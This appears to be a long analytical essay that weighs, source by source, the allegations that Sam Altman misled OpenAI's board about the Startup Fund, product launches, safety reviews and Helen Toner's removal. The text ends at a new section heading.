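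In April 2023 someone filed documents with California's Secretary of State that named a new company, Vespers Inc., as manager of the fund's general partner. The newsletter Non-GAAP Investing speculated that Vespers might be a front for hidden transactions. According to Business Insider's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), OpenAI's spokesperson said the documents were fabricated and that the company had not known of them until a journalist asked in July 2023. The newsletter identified no hidden transaction, and the federal form named Altman only weeks after the California filing, so the episode is poor evidence against him. But it suggests that by July 2023 people at OpenAI had a reason to check who legally controlled the fund.

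An SEC filing dated 29 March 2024 removed Altman as the fund's owner and controller, Hu reported, and Hathaway took over. The fund by then had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. OpenAI had told Axios in February that it might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that its priority was to establish a new board first. The transfer came three weeks after Altman rejoined the board, which fits that order.

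Altman still controlled the fund when the directors dismissed him in November 2023. Because OpenAI did not own the fund, the board could not simply appoint someone else to run it. Axios asked whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping it had he stayed fired, and OpenAI did not answer. The possibility that a fired chief executive could keep such a fund is a good reason for a board to care who controls it, whether or not that person profits from it.

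OpenAI has reportedly chosen a more conventional arrangement for its second fund. In August 2026 the fund was said to be $400 million, with OpenAI as its only investor, according to Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*.

Altman's ownership of the fund is the best-established part of the allegation. Regulatory filings show it, and OpenAI confirmed it when explaining why the company had put the fund in his name.

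### Did he stand to gain?

OpenAI says Altman did not conceal his ownership of the fund. When he gave up control, the company said the original arrangement had been temporary and had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", Quartz reported. The most natural reading is that he had invested none of his own money and had no right to any of the profits. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of reporting on the dismissal, also reports that he earned no fees or carried interest.

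Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. This is the only sworn statement about his earnings from the fund in the public accounts, and it is narrower than OpenAI's statement. Carried interest is often not paid for many years, because a fund must first sell its investments at a profit. Someone who held a right to future profits in 2021 and gave it up in 2024 could therefore truthfully say that he was never paid.

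OpenAI's statement rules that possibility out, but a spokesperson gave it to reporters without publishing the contracts behind it. The agreement between the partners would show how they split the profits, which Form D does not. Still, Altman probably had no financial stake in the fund. Toner did not accuse him of taking money from it, and Musk's lawyers, who had good reason to look for such a payment, are not reported to have shown the jury one.

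A class action filed against OpenAI in June 2023 alleged that some participants in the fund had obtained a stake in OpenAI itself. If Altman had been one of them, his statements that he had no interest in the company would have been false. But the passage that Non-GAAP Investing quotes does not name him, and the lawyers made the claim "upon information and belief", a phrase for allegations that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

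If the fund paid Altman nothing, owning it did not by itself give him a financial interest in OpenAI. The fund invested in other companies, so even a share of its profits would have been a stake in those startups rather than in OpenAI. That stake could still have created a conflict of interest if OpenAI gave the startups better access or prices than their competitors. Molo also challenged Altman over an indirect interest in OpenAI that he held through another company, not the Startup Fund, and had not mentioned in his 2023 Senate testimony.

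### Why was it in his name?

After the directors learned that Altman owned the fund, executives first told them this was a temporary tax measure and then said the fund had been faster to set up that way, according to TBPN Digest. A spokesperson also cited speed to Axios in February 2024, saying that "we wanted to get started quickly" and that putting the fund in Altman's name was easiest because of OpenAI's structure.

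At the trial, Altman again gave a tax explanation. He said he had temporarily held the general partner position because he was "the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity", and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else had held it. Lopatto and Field do not say what those consequences were.

The two reasons are compatible, although directors who heard one and then the other could reasonably have become suspicious. If giving the fund to a colleague with equity would have created a tax problem, solving it would have taken time, and using Altman would have been quicker. The spokesperson may have meant this when referring to OpenAI's structure. On the available account, other executives changed their explanation to the board, so the change is weak evidence about Altman's honesty.

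His answer explains why another executive did not hold the position, but not why OpenAI could not own the general partner itself, or why Hathaway could not have held it from the start. Hathaway took over in 2024, and he was already signing for a related investment vehicle before then, according to Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of public records. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) listing for that vehicle is dated 2 February, almost two months before Altman gave up the main fund. There may have been good legal reasons why this was harder in 2021, but Altman's reported testimony does not include any.

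Calling the arrangement "temporary" is also generous. The fund began raising money in October 2021, according to Non-GAAP Investing, and Altman controlled it until the end of March 2024, about 29 months later. Stopgap arrangements can last for years when nothing forces a change, but the longer this one lasted, the more chances Altman had to mention it to the board.

### Did the board know?

Toner says the board did not know that Altman owned the fund. She can speak firsthand about what she knew, but less certainly about what every other director knew, especially since she joined the board in 2021, the year the fund started, and might have missed an earlier discussion.

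The story of how the directors found out comes mainly from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman biographer. According to TBPN Digest, a board member overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the directors later discovered that Altman personally owned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, also says board members were surprised to learn he owned it. Both versions seem to come from the same reporting, so they should count as one account. That account is plausible and agrees with Toner's, but the board member at the party is unnamed.

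The allegation about what "the board" knew makes most sense as a claim about the outside directors. Altman was a director himself and knew, and Brockman or Sutskever might have known through their jobs at the company.

OpenAI's rules barred directors with a financial stake from some votes, so Altman's claim to have no stake affected which decisions he could take part in. Even if his ownership of the fund did not count as a stake, the other directors needed to know about it to check. What the law required him to disclose is a separate question.

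Some directors also feared that Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure", according to a New York Times report that Non-GAAP Investing quotes. The fear was reasonable, since the nonprofit's board did not control a fund that used OpenAI's name. But the quoted passage does not identify any investment that Altman made to avoid the board's scrutiny.

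The simplest of Altman's possible defenses is that the ownership was never secret, because the SEC filings were public and any director could have looked them up. The filings are only weak evidence against a deliberate plan to hide it, since securities rules require them whether or not the person named wants the attention. They also don't show that he told anyone, and directors have no obvious reason to search federal records to find out whether their company owns a fund that bears its name.

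He might also have assumed that OpenAI's lawyers had explained the structure to the board, or considered it a technicality because he was not being paid. Either would make the omission an honest mistake. His testimony makes the second explanation somewhat harder to accept. He said he held the position because he had no equity, so someone had considered how ownership of the fund related to financial interests in OpenAI. He might then have been expected to mention the fund when he told the board he had no such interest. Still, he could have believed that an unpaid position was irrelevant.

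In its public replies, OpenAI mostly explains why Altman held the fund and denies that he profited. It does not say that he told the outside directors about it before they found out. Its April 2024 statement opened with "As previously communicated" but did not say to whom, and OpenAI had given the press much the same explanation two months earlier. At the trial, Altman said that his conflicts were "fully disclosed", in The Mendocino Voice's paraphrase, but he was answering questions about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in.

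If OpenAI had board minutes or an email from 2021 showing that Altman had disclosed his ownership, it could easily have denied Toner's allegation. No such record has surfaced. This is only modest evidence that he had not disclosed it, because the case depended on promises to Musk, and OpenAI's lawyers had little need to answer every complaint about the old board.

Altman most likely left the outside directors unaware for well over a year that he controlled a fund they took to be OpenAI's, which is a real failure to inform them. Showing that he concealed this would require evidence that he knew they had misunderstood and chose not to correct them, for example that he avoided a director's direct question or told colleagues to keep quiet. Neither Toner's allegation nor the accounts of Hagey's reporting include such evidence. A write-up by the podcast network TWiT of an interview with Hagey called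 the discovery of Altman's ownership "perhaps most damning", which seems too strong.

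## What was the board not told about product releases and safety reviews?

In her 2024 interview, Toner said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. She did not describe the occasions. Meyer (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* that, if her allegations were true, the board's decision to fire Altman was not at all surprising.

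According to later reporting and testimony, Altman told the directors that reviewers had approved some GPT-4 features when they had not, and did not mention that Microsoft had tested the model in India without approval. He also allegedly told a colleague that a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no safety review. The best-known complaint is that the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch. It is older than most of the others and has the strongest factual support, but it is probably the least serious.

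### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models and features before release to assess whether they were safe enough for users. It was not part of the board of directors, which governed the nonprofit and could dismiss the chief executive.

The safety body's membership is less clear. Two summaries of Keach Hagey's reporting, TBPN Digest and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describe a joint safety body with Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's models into its products. People from both companies presumably sat on it. Its rules matter more here than its membership because they would show which releases needed approval and whether a modest update to an existing model counted as a new one.

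Toner considered these reviews imprecise. Robertson and colleagues reported her testimony that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, neither passing nor missing a review proved whether a model was safe. But a review did mean that someone other than the people eager to release a model had looked at it first.

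The outside directors could not easily check any of this themselves. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and that he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person. Both seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with the company's operations, though he found it hard to assess. Sarah Eddy, the OpenAI lawyer questioning him, seemed to be suggesting that the directors were too remote from the company to judge it. That criticism may be fair, but directors who are rarely at the office also depend more on what the chief executive tells them.

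According to TBPN Digest, the board also spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to appoint, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates that other directors wanted. Although blocking a candidate openly is not a lack of candor, it would have left the directors relying on management for safety information for longer, so an inaccurate report from Altman could have done more damage.

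### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner repeated under oath her claim that the directors learned about it from social media. In Business Insider's account of her deposition, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first became aware of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true if the employee's question came first and the directors then saw screenshots on social media, and neither account has the news coming from Altman.

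Zilis's testimony supports Toner's account. Robertson and colleagues reported that the first concern about Altman she raised internally was "that whole massive thing happening without any semblance of board communication". She also said the "entire board" had complained. That can't be literally right, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors too and helped run the company that launched the product, so the people left out were the directors who worked elsewhere.

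OpenAI has not really disputed that the board wasn't told about ChatGPT's release in advance. Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for months, which amounts to saying there was little to report.

There is good evidence that people at OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT's launch. BNN Bloomberg (2024) called the launch "relatively quiet", and the chatbot became a huge hit only over the following days and weeks. The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realize it had launched. Some who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Zilis's phrase "massive thing" describes what ChatGPT became, but Altman had to decide whether to tell the directors before anyone knew how popular it would be.

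A board would not usually expect notice of an individual product. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board oversees the people who manage an organization rather than managing it itself, according to Piedmont Exedra. Directors of a software company would expect to hear about a release that might change its finances, legal exposure or reputation, but not about every experiment. In November 2022, many of ChatGPT's makers saw it as an experiment.

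But OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary software company, were supposed to make sure that the company developed AI for the benefit of humanity, so how it released its models to the public was close to the center of their work. Telling them about ChatGPT before its release would have taken one short email. Taylor and Summers were right that the underlying model was not new, but most of the people using GPT-3.5 before then were software developers, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT. The same model can cause different problems when millions of people with no technical background use it for advice.

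Any delay in telling the board after the launch may be harder to excuse than the lack of advance notice. Altman could not have known on 29 November that ChatGPT would be a sensation, but he must have known within a week or so. If the directors were still relying on Twitter by then, he could not defend that by saying ChatGPT had seemed minor. However, Toner and Zilis complain mainly about the lack of advance notice, and their published accounts do not establish when Altman first briefed the board.

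Board minutes from that autumn would help show whether it was unusual for Altman not to tell the directors about a public chatbot. The omission would look odd if he was telling them about smaller matters, but ordinary if they met rarely and mostly discussed money and strategy. It would also matter whether any director had previously asked to hear about releases.

On the present evidence, Altman should have told the board, but his failure to do so is only a weak sign of dishonesty, because he had no obvious reason to hide a product that OpenAI was about to announce publicly.

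### The GPT-4 features

The allegation about GPT-4's features is more damaging because Altman allegedly told the directors something untrue. At a board meeting in the winter of 2022, he reportedly said that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one had approval.

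This account again comes from Hagey's reporting, through TBPN Digest and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, so it counts as one source. Toner is an obvious possible source for it, since she asked for the documents. If she was the source, the account and her 2024 remark about inaccurate safety information don't independently confirm each other.

If Hagey's account is accurate, this episode is among the closest matches to what the board alleged in November 2023. Altman was speaking to the directors at a board meeting about the company's main check on risky releases. He was also telling them whether a committee had approved something, which can be looked up and leaves much less room for good-faith disagreement than whether a chatbot is important enough to mention.

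Altman could still have been wrong without intending to mislead the board. The reviewers might have told OpenAI informally that they would approve all three features, then finished the paperwork for only one. They might have approved the other two on conditions that Altman left out or did not know about. A colleague might also have briefed him badly. Chief executives often repeat what subordinates tell them, and may not check every detail before a long board meeting.

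These explanations would be easy to test. The safety board's records should show what it had approved by the date of the meeting, and Altman's briefing notes might show what his staff had told him. His behavior afterwards would be just as revealing, because someone who discovers that he has misinformed his directors about two safety approvals would normally correct himself. If Altman did that, the episode was probably a mistake. It looks worse if Toner had to correct the record herself, though that would not prove he knew the truth when he spoke.

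Altman gave a general answer under oath, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider. He added that he had only been trying to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity. His answer denies an intent to deceive, but it could be true even if he gave the directors wrong information about the approvals, so it does not settle whether Hagey's account is right.

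Without the records, it is reasonable to believe that Toner found a real discrepancy, though it is unclear whether Altman lied. The account is specific, and OpenAI could refute it from its own files if it were false.

### Microsoft's test in India

Around the same time, by Hagey's account, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's formal approval. TBPN Digest reports that Altman and Brockman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting. An independent board member learned of it only afterwards, from a hallway conversation.

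The allegation is that Altman withheld Microsoft's test from the directors after it took place. To show that, an accuser would have to establish that he knew of the missing approval by the time of the meeting. Microsoft's decision to run the test is not evidence that he was dishonest, since he may not have approved it or known about it beforehand.

Hagey's account makes it likely, but does not prove, that Altman knew about the breach before the meeting. Someone in the hallway knew about it, so the news was already circulating, and a chief executive would probably have heard about a breach involving his company's largest investor. But executives can hear news late, especially bad news. Brockman's silence doesn't resolve the question, because both men may have known and chosen to say nothing, neither may have known, or both may have thought the matter too small to raise. An email to Altman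 about the test, dated before the meeting, would resolve it.

If Altman did know about the test, he had a much stronger reason to speak up than he had with ChatGPT. GPT-4 was a new and more capable model, and OpenAI had not yet decided whether it was ready for the public. Microsoft had also bypassed a process it took part in. The directors needed to know whether the safety board could hold back OpenAI's most powerful partner, and that mattered more than whether this test did any harm. Altman had plenty of time to bring it up during a six-hour meeting.

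Schizer took a similar view when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before the safety review. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem", he answered, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Schizer, who was charging Musk's side $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. His answer supports the claim that the directors needed to know about such a test, but he had no knowledge of whether Altman had kept it from them.

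If the breach was minor, that was a better reason for the directors not to panic than for not telling them, because it was their job to decide how much a breach of the safety process mattered. It may have been minor. Hagey's account concerns a missing formal approval, so reviewers may have discussed the test informally, and a small trial is different from a full release.

The silence would look worse if the meeting took place after the directors had complained about ChatGPT, because Altman would have just learned that they objected to finding out about releases from other people. But "winter 2022" is too vague to show which came first.

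### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more up-to-date version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. In a video deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported this as testimony that Altman had lied to her.

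Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her testimony that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

Some coverage conflates this episode with the test in India. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported McCauley as testifying that Altman had wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review "before its launch in India". The dates make this very unlikely. Microsoft's test involved GPT-4 itself, before its public release in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo came out months later. The sentence is a reporter's paraphrase, so the mistake could be the reporter's or McCauley's. If it was hers, that is a reason for some caution about her memory of the details.

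| | The test in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| When | Winter 2022 | 2023 |
| What Altman allegedly did | Did not mention the test to the directors | Told Murati that the lawyers required no review |
| Type of allegation | Withholding | False statement |
| Main source | Hagey's reporting | Murati's sworn testimony |
| Did the safety board review the model first? | Reportedly not formally | Yes, according to Murati |

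Molo also described the GPT-4 Turbo episode differently from Murati. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But according to Murati, the model did go through the safety board because she insisted on it, and her complaint is about what Altman told her.

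Murati is a strong witness on some of this because she was a party to both conversations and testified under oath. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage Altman. But Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, which a witness trying to damage him would probably have left out.

Her evidence is weaker on whether Altman knew that his statement was false. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reported that a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no". She seems to have drawn that conclusion mainly from the mismatch with Kwon's account. But "not the same thing" could mean several things. Kwon may have told Altman that a review was required, which would leave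 Altman little excuse. Or Kwon may have said something vague about an updated model, which Altman heard as permission. Kwon may also never have discussed the matter with him.

Altman might have spoken to a different lawyer. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. If someone else was running the legal department by then, Kwon might not have known everything its lawyers had told Altman. At the trial, Altman said only that he disagreed with the witnesses who accused him of misleading them, and did not give his account of this conversation. Kwon's sworn account of what he told Altman, or a message from any lawyer saying that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, would do more to settle the question than further testimony from Murati.

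Sutskever told the directors the story before they dismissed Altman, in the long memo he sent them that autumn. He titled the section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). In his deposition, he confirmed that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

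Eddy then asked Sutskever if he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", Sutskever said. He had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was secondhand. He did not withdraw the accusation, and said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

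Nobody seems to have taken up that invitation before the vote. Sutskever did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak with the people he had named in the memo. A short conversation with Kwon could have told them whether their best-documented example of a false statement about safety was sound. They were keeping their discussions secret from Altman, and may not have asked Kwon because they feared he would tell Altman. As a result, they relied on one person's account of what two others had said.

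Three former colleagues made the same accusation, but as far as the public accounts show, Sutskever's memo and McCauley's testimony both depend on what Murati reported. They therefore add little to her evidence.

The GPT-4 Turbo statement also fits the board's public charge only indirectly. The directors said that Altman had not been candid with them, but he made this statement to his chief technology officer. If he misreported a safety decision to her, the directors could reasonably have thought he might do the same to them, though that is an inference about his general reliability.

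The earlier episode with the GPT-4 features strengthens the inference. In both cases, Altman allegedly said that someone had cleared a release when they had not, and both errors would have let OpenAI ship sooner. Toner reportedly discovered the earlier discrepancy from documents, and Murati discovered the later one by asking Kwon, so the discoveries look independent. If Altman was merely careless, he should sometimes have said that a review was still outstanding when it had finished. But such mistakes cause only a few days' delay and are soon forgotten, so nobody would have collected screenshots of them for the board.

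## Did Altman misrepresent directors' views to one another?

Altman made the disputed remark about GPT-4 Turbo to a colleague, but Toner says he also lied to directors in October 2023 while trying to get her off the board. He allegedly told at least one director that another, reportedly McCauley, wanted Toner gone. The directors supposedly compared notes and found that McCauley had said no such thing. If true, this fits the board's public charge better than the complaint about ChatGPT's launch does, because Altman would have deceived directors in a decision about who should oversee him. Sworn testimony confirms that he discussed Toner's departure with another director, but no published testimony confirms the alleged remark about McCauley.

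### What Toner's paper said

In October 2023 Toner's employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Decoding Intentions*, which she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. According to CSET's summary, the paper examines how governments and companies can convince one another that they mean what they say about AI. It recommends "costly signals", statements or actions that the sender can't back out of without political, reputational or financial harm. One example is a public promise to test AI models, which would be embarrassing to break. The paper applies the idea to military AI, democratic governments' AI policies and companies releasing large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Most of it is not about OpenAI.

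In the case study on companies, the authors considered OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks. They wrote that researchers interested in those risks had received it well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Rivals had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a fast-track "green lane" through its internal reviews. The authors thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed other people's criticisms of OpenAI, over copyright, the working conditions of people who labeled its data, and how easily users could get around its safeguards.

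"Decoding Intentions" was more favorable to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper interpreted this delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had appeared to spur.

The paper's tone was mild, and these passages dealt with public events. It even acknowledged that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model already in wide use. Taylor and Summers made much the same point against Toner the following year. But few readers could have missed that the paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, or that one of its authors sat on OpenAI's board.

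### Altman's complaint

Altman raised the paper with Toner directly. Futurism, citing a November 2023 New York Times report, described an email in which he said the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating the company. He wrote that he did not feel they were "on the same page on the damage of all this", and added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

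Futurism presented the email as the reprimand itself. It reads more like Altman telling someone else about a conversation with Toner, and some readers of the original report understood that he sent it to colleagues. If so, he was already telling others at OpenAI about the dispute, though the quoted lines do not mention removing her.

The email is good evidence that Altman was upset, and of why. The Times reported seeing it, and Toner does not dispute that he objected. His worry was also reasonable, because a regulator could quote a director's criticism of OpenAI's launches more effectively than an outsider's, even if the director had written it for a university.

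The two may already have been on poor terms. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) relayed anonymous accounts of earlier clashes between them. Because they are anonymous, these accounts deserve little weight, but they are a reason not to assume the paper was Altman's only grievance.

### What he allegedly told the other directors

The best evidence of an effort to remove Toner comes from Sutskever. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether he had discussed with anyone that Toner might be asked to leave. He said he had discussed it "at least, with Sam", but did not remember the specifics. This testimony is firsthand, though he did not say which of them raised the subject. Eddy did not ask whether Altman had told him anything about McCauley's opinion.

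In her May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman "started lying to other board members" after the paper came out. According to Transformer, this matched earlier reporting by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. But Toner did not say what he had told them, name the directors, or mention McCauley. She was the subject of these conversations, so she presumably learned of them from the other directors, which would make her account of what Altman said secondhand.

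| Part of the story | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Altman objected to the paper | An email reported by The New York Times |
| He discussed Toner's departure with another director | Sutskever's sworn testimony |
| He lied to directors to get her removed | Toner's named but unsworn interview |
| He said McCauley wanted her gone | Anonymous press reports |
| The directors found out by comparing notes | Anonymous press reports |

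The newspapers' sources may have included Toner or McCauley, so the reports and the interview may not be independent.

Robertson and colleagues, who covered the trial live as the jury watched Toner's deposition, reported no testimony about the paper or about McCauley being misquoted. Toner's sworn remark about Altman's habit of putting words in other people's mouths matches this allegation, but the published accounts do not connect it to October 2023.

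Proving the allegation would take evidence of what McCauley told Altman about Toner, if anything, and of how Altman described McCauley's position to a second director. Perhaps only Altman took part in both conversations, so comparing notes was a sensible way for the two directors to catch a discrepancy. If they did so within days, their memories would have been fresh, but they could still have been wrong about how the discrepancy arose.

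McCauley might have agreed that the paper was unwise, and Altman might have thought she also agreed that Toner should leave the board. He might also have said that he expected McCauley to support the idea, and the director he told might have remembered him saying that she already did. People canvassing for votes often hear more support than others have offered. These explanations are less plausible if Altman gave a definite account of a conversation that never took place, or told several directors that McCauley held this view. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened.

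### Why one seat mattered

A dispute over a think-tank paper would have mattered less on a full board. Several directors had left for different reasons, and those who remained could not agree on replacements. They reportedly deadlocked over an AI safety expert, for example. The board was split between three executives and three independent directors, so neither group could add or remove anyone without support from the other.

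Toner's departure would have broken the tie. The table shows what could have followed if the executives had voted together and used their majority to appoint allies of Altman.

| | Directors | Votes needed | Executives | Altman's new allies | Independent directors of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Toner leaves | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| First appointment | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
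| Second appointment | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

After the second appointment, Altman, Brockman and the two new directors would have had four of the seven votes, enough to control the board even if Sutskever had turned against them.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar argument within days of the dismissal, in a comment that the software developer Willison (2023) reposted. Gwern thought Altman was using "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to gain a permanent majority, and that a chief executive so experienced with boards must have known what he was doing. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that Altman stood to gain from Toner's removal. He could have understood this and still sincerely believed that she had harmed the company. Gwern was also an outsider inferring Altman's motive from press reports.

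If there was a plan to remove Toner and she refused to resign, the three executives on the board needed a fourth vote, which could come only from D'Angelo or McCauley. A false report of McCauley's opinion could have helped persuade D'Angelo, who might have been reluctant to be the only independent director voting against a colleague. It might also have led Toner to resign quietly, if she believed that her closest ally on the board wanted her to. There is no public evidence that Altman used the claim in either way, and the director he allegedly misled remains unnamed.

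Sutskever was the other obstacle, though Altman apparently did not know it. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That opportunity came when other directors left. Even without Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have had three of the five votes, enough to dismiss Altman, but they would have lost that majority once Altman gained another ally on the board.

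The same arithmetic gave the independent directors a reason to move quickly once they learned of the effort against Toner, and an interest in interpreting Altman's conversations harshly. Even if they were already discussing his dismissal, as Toner says, this episode may well have affected its timing.

### Was there a fair case against Toner?

The strongest support for Altman's complaint comes from Sutskever, who voted to dismiss him. Asked whether it had been appropriate for an OpenAI director to publish the paper, Sutskever said, "I thought it was not far from obviously inappropriate," and called it a strange thing for Toner to do. When Eddy asked if he had supported removing her or asking her to leave, he answered, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

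Sutskever had little to gain by taking Altman's side, since he wanted Altman out and Toner was one of the directors whose votes he needed. He may have objected to the paper strongly enough to support Altman anyway, or he may have told Altman what Altman wanted to hear to hide his own plans. The second explanation could explain why he expressed support, but not his criticism of the paper, which he repeated under oath two years later. He also admitted that he no longer recalled what the paper had criticized, only that it had praised Anthropic, so his testimony is better evidence of how a colleague reacted to it than of whether its analysis was fair.

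As a director, Toner could question Altman at meetings, ask for documents and vote, so she had less need than an outside researcher to criticize OpenAI in print. Readers might also have assumed that she was drawing on inside knowledge, or that the board agreed with her. And since she complained that Altman did not warn directors about ChatGPT, she should have appreciated why he might want a warning about her published criticism.

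OpenAI's directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of the company's reputation, and Toner took that duty very seriously. Sutskever testified that when executives told the directors after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, she replied to the effect that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Many people found that view alarming, but a director who holds it could reasonably think that an honest comparison of AI companies serves the mission even when her own company does badly in it. Toner's paper was also ordinary work for the research center that employed her, and nothing in its passages about OpenAI suggests that she disclosed the company's secrets.

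Eddy tried to show that Toner was partial to Anthropic. She pointed to Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker connected with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever knew only vaguely about the association. A link through a former employer and a marriage is a weak reason to think Toner slanted a research paper.

The other evidence is more substantial. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it. He recalled Toner as the most supportive director and said none of the others had been against the idea, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended almost immediately. Altman could not have relied on the proposal when he tried to remove Toner about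 three weeks earlier. An OpenAI executive could understandably see it as confirming earlier suspicions, although by that weekend the directors urgently needed someone to run the company.

Altman therefore had fair grounds to complain, and probably to ask that directors give notice before publishing anything about OpenAI. The case for removing Toner over a few passages in a policy paper was much weaker, but he was entitled to make it. Chief executives often speak to directors one at a time before raising a difficult subject at a meeting, and telling each of them that a colleague should go is not dishonest.

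### Was the case made honestly?

If Altman invented McCauley's support, even a valid complaint about the paper would not excuse it, because the other directors had to decide whether Toner should remain and were entitled to know what their colleagues thought. A director who finds the paper harmless can still recognize that the evidence of a lie is incomplete.

Altman has not publicly answered this allegation in detail. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied at the trial having misled anyone in the company, which, taken literally, includes his fellow directors. But in the published accounts of his testimony, he does not say whom he spoke to about Toner or what he told them about McCauley. His general explanation, that he and the board misunderstood each other, could apply more easily here than to a written safety approval, because people often leave a conversation with different ideas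 of what they agreed.

Altman probably gave at least one director a wrong impression of a colleague's position. Toner made the accusation under her own name, and none of the several directors who could have contradicted her is known to have done so. It is less certain whether he did so knowingly, because the public evidence does not include his words or McCauley's. Any messages he exchanged with directors in late October 2023 would help establish this, as would sworn answers from McCauley and the director he allegedly misled. WilmerHale's unpublished report may contain some of those answers.

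Sutskever's memo accused Altman of doing something similar to his executives, by pitting them against one another.

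## What did senior executives tell the directors about Altman's management?

Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Murati, the chief technology officer, complained about Altman to the independent directors in autumn 2023. They said he told colleagues contradictory things, undermined the people who reported to him and set them against one another. Both repeated the complaints under oath, although they had helped bring him back within days of his dismissal. Their evidence makes it likely that Altman was confusing and sometimes unreliable to work for. It is weaker support for the charge that he lied, because Sutskever took much of his material from Murati without checking it, and some of his examples describe bad management rather than false statements.

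### The message of September 2017

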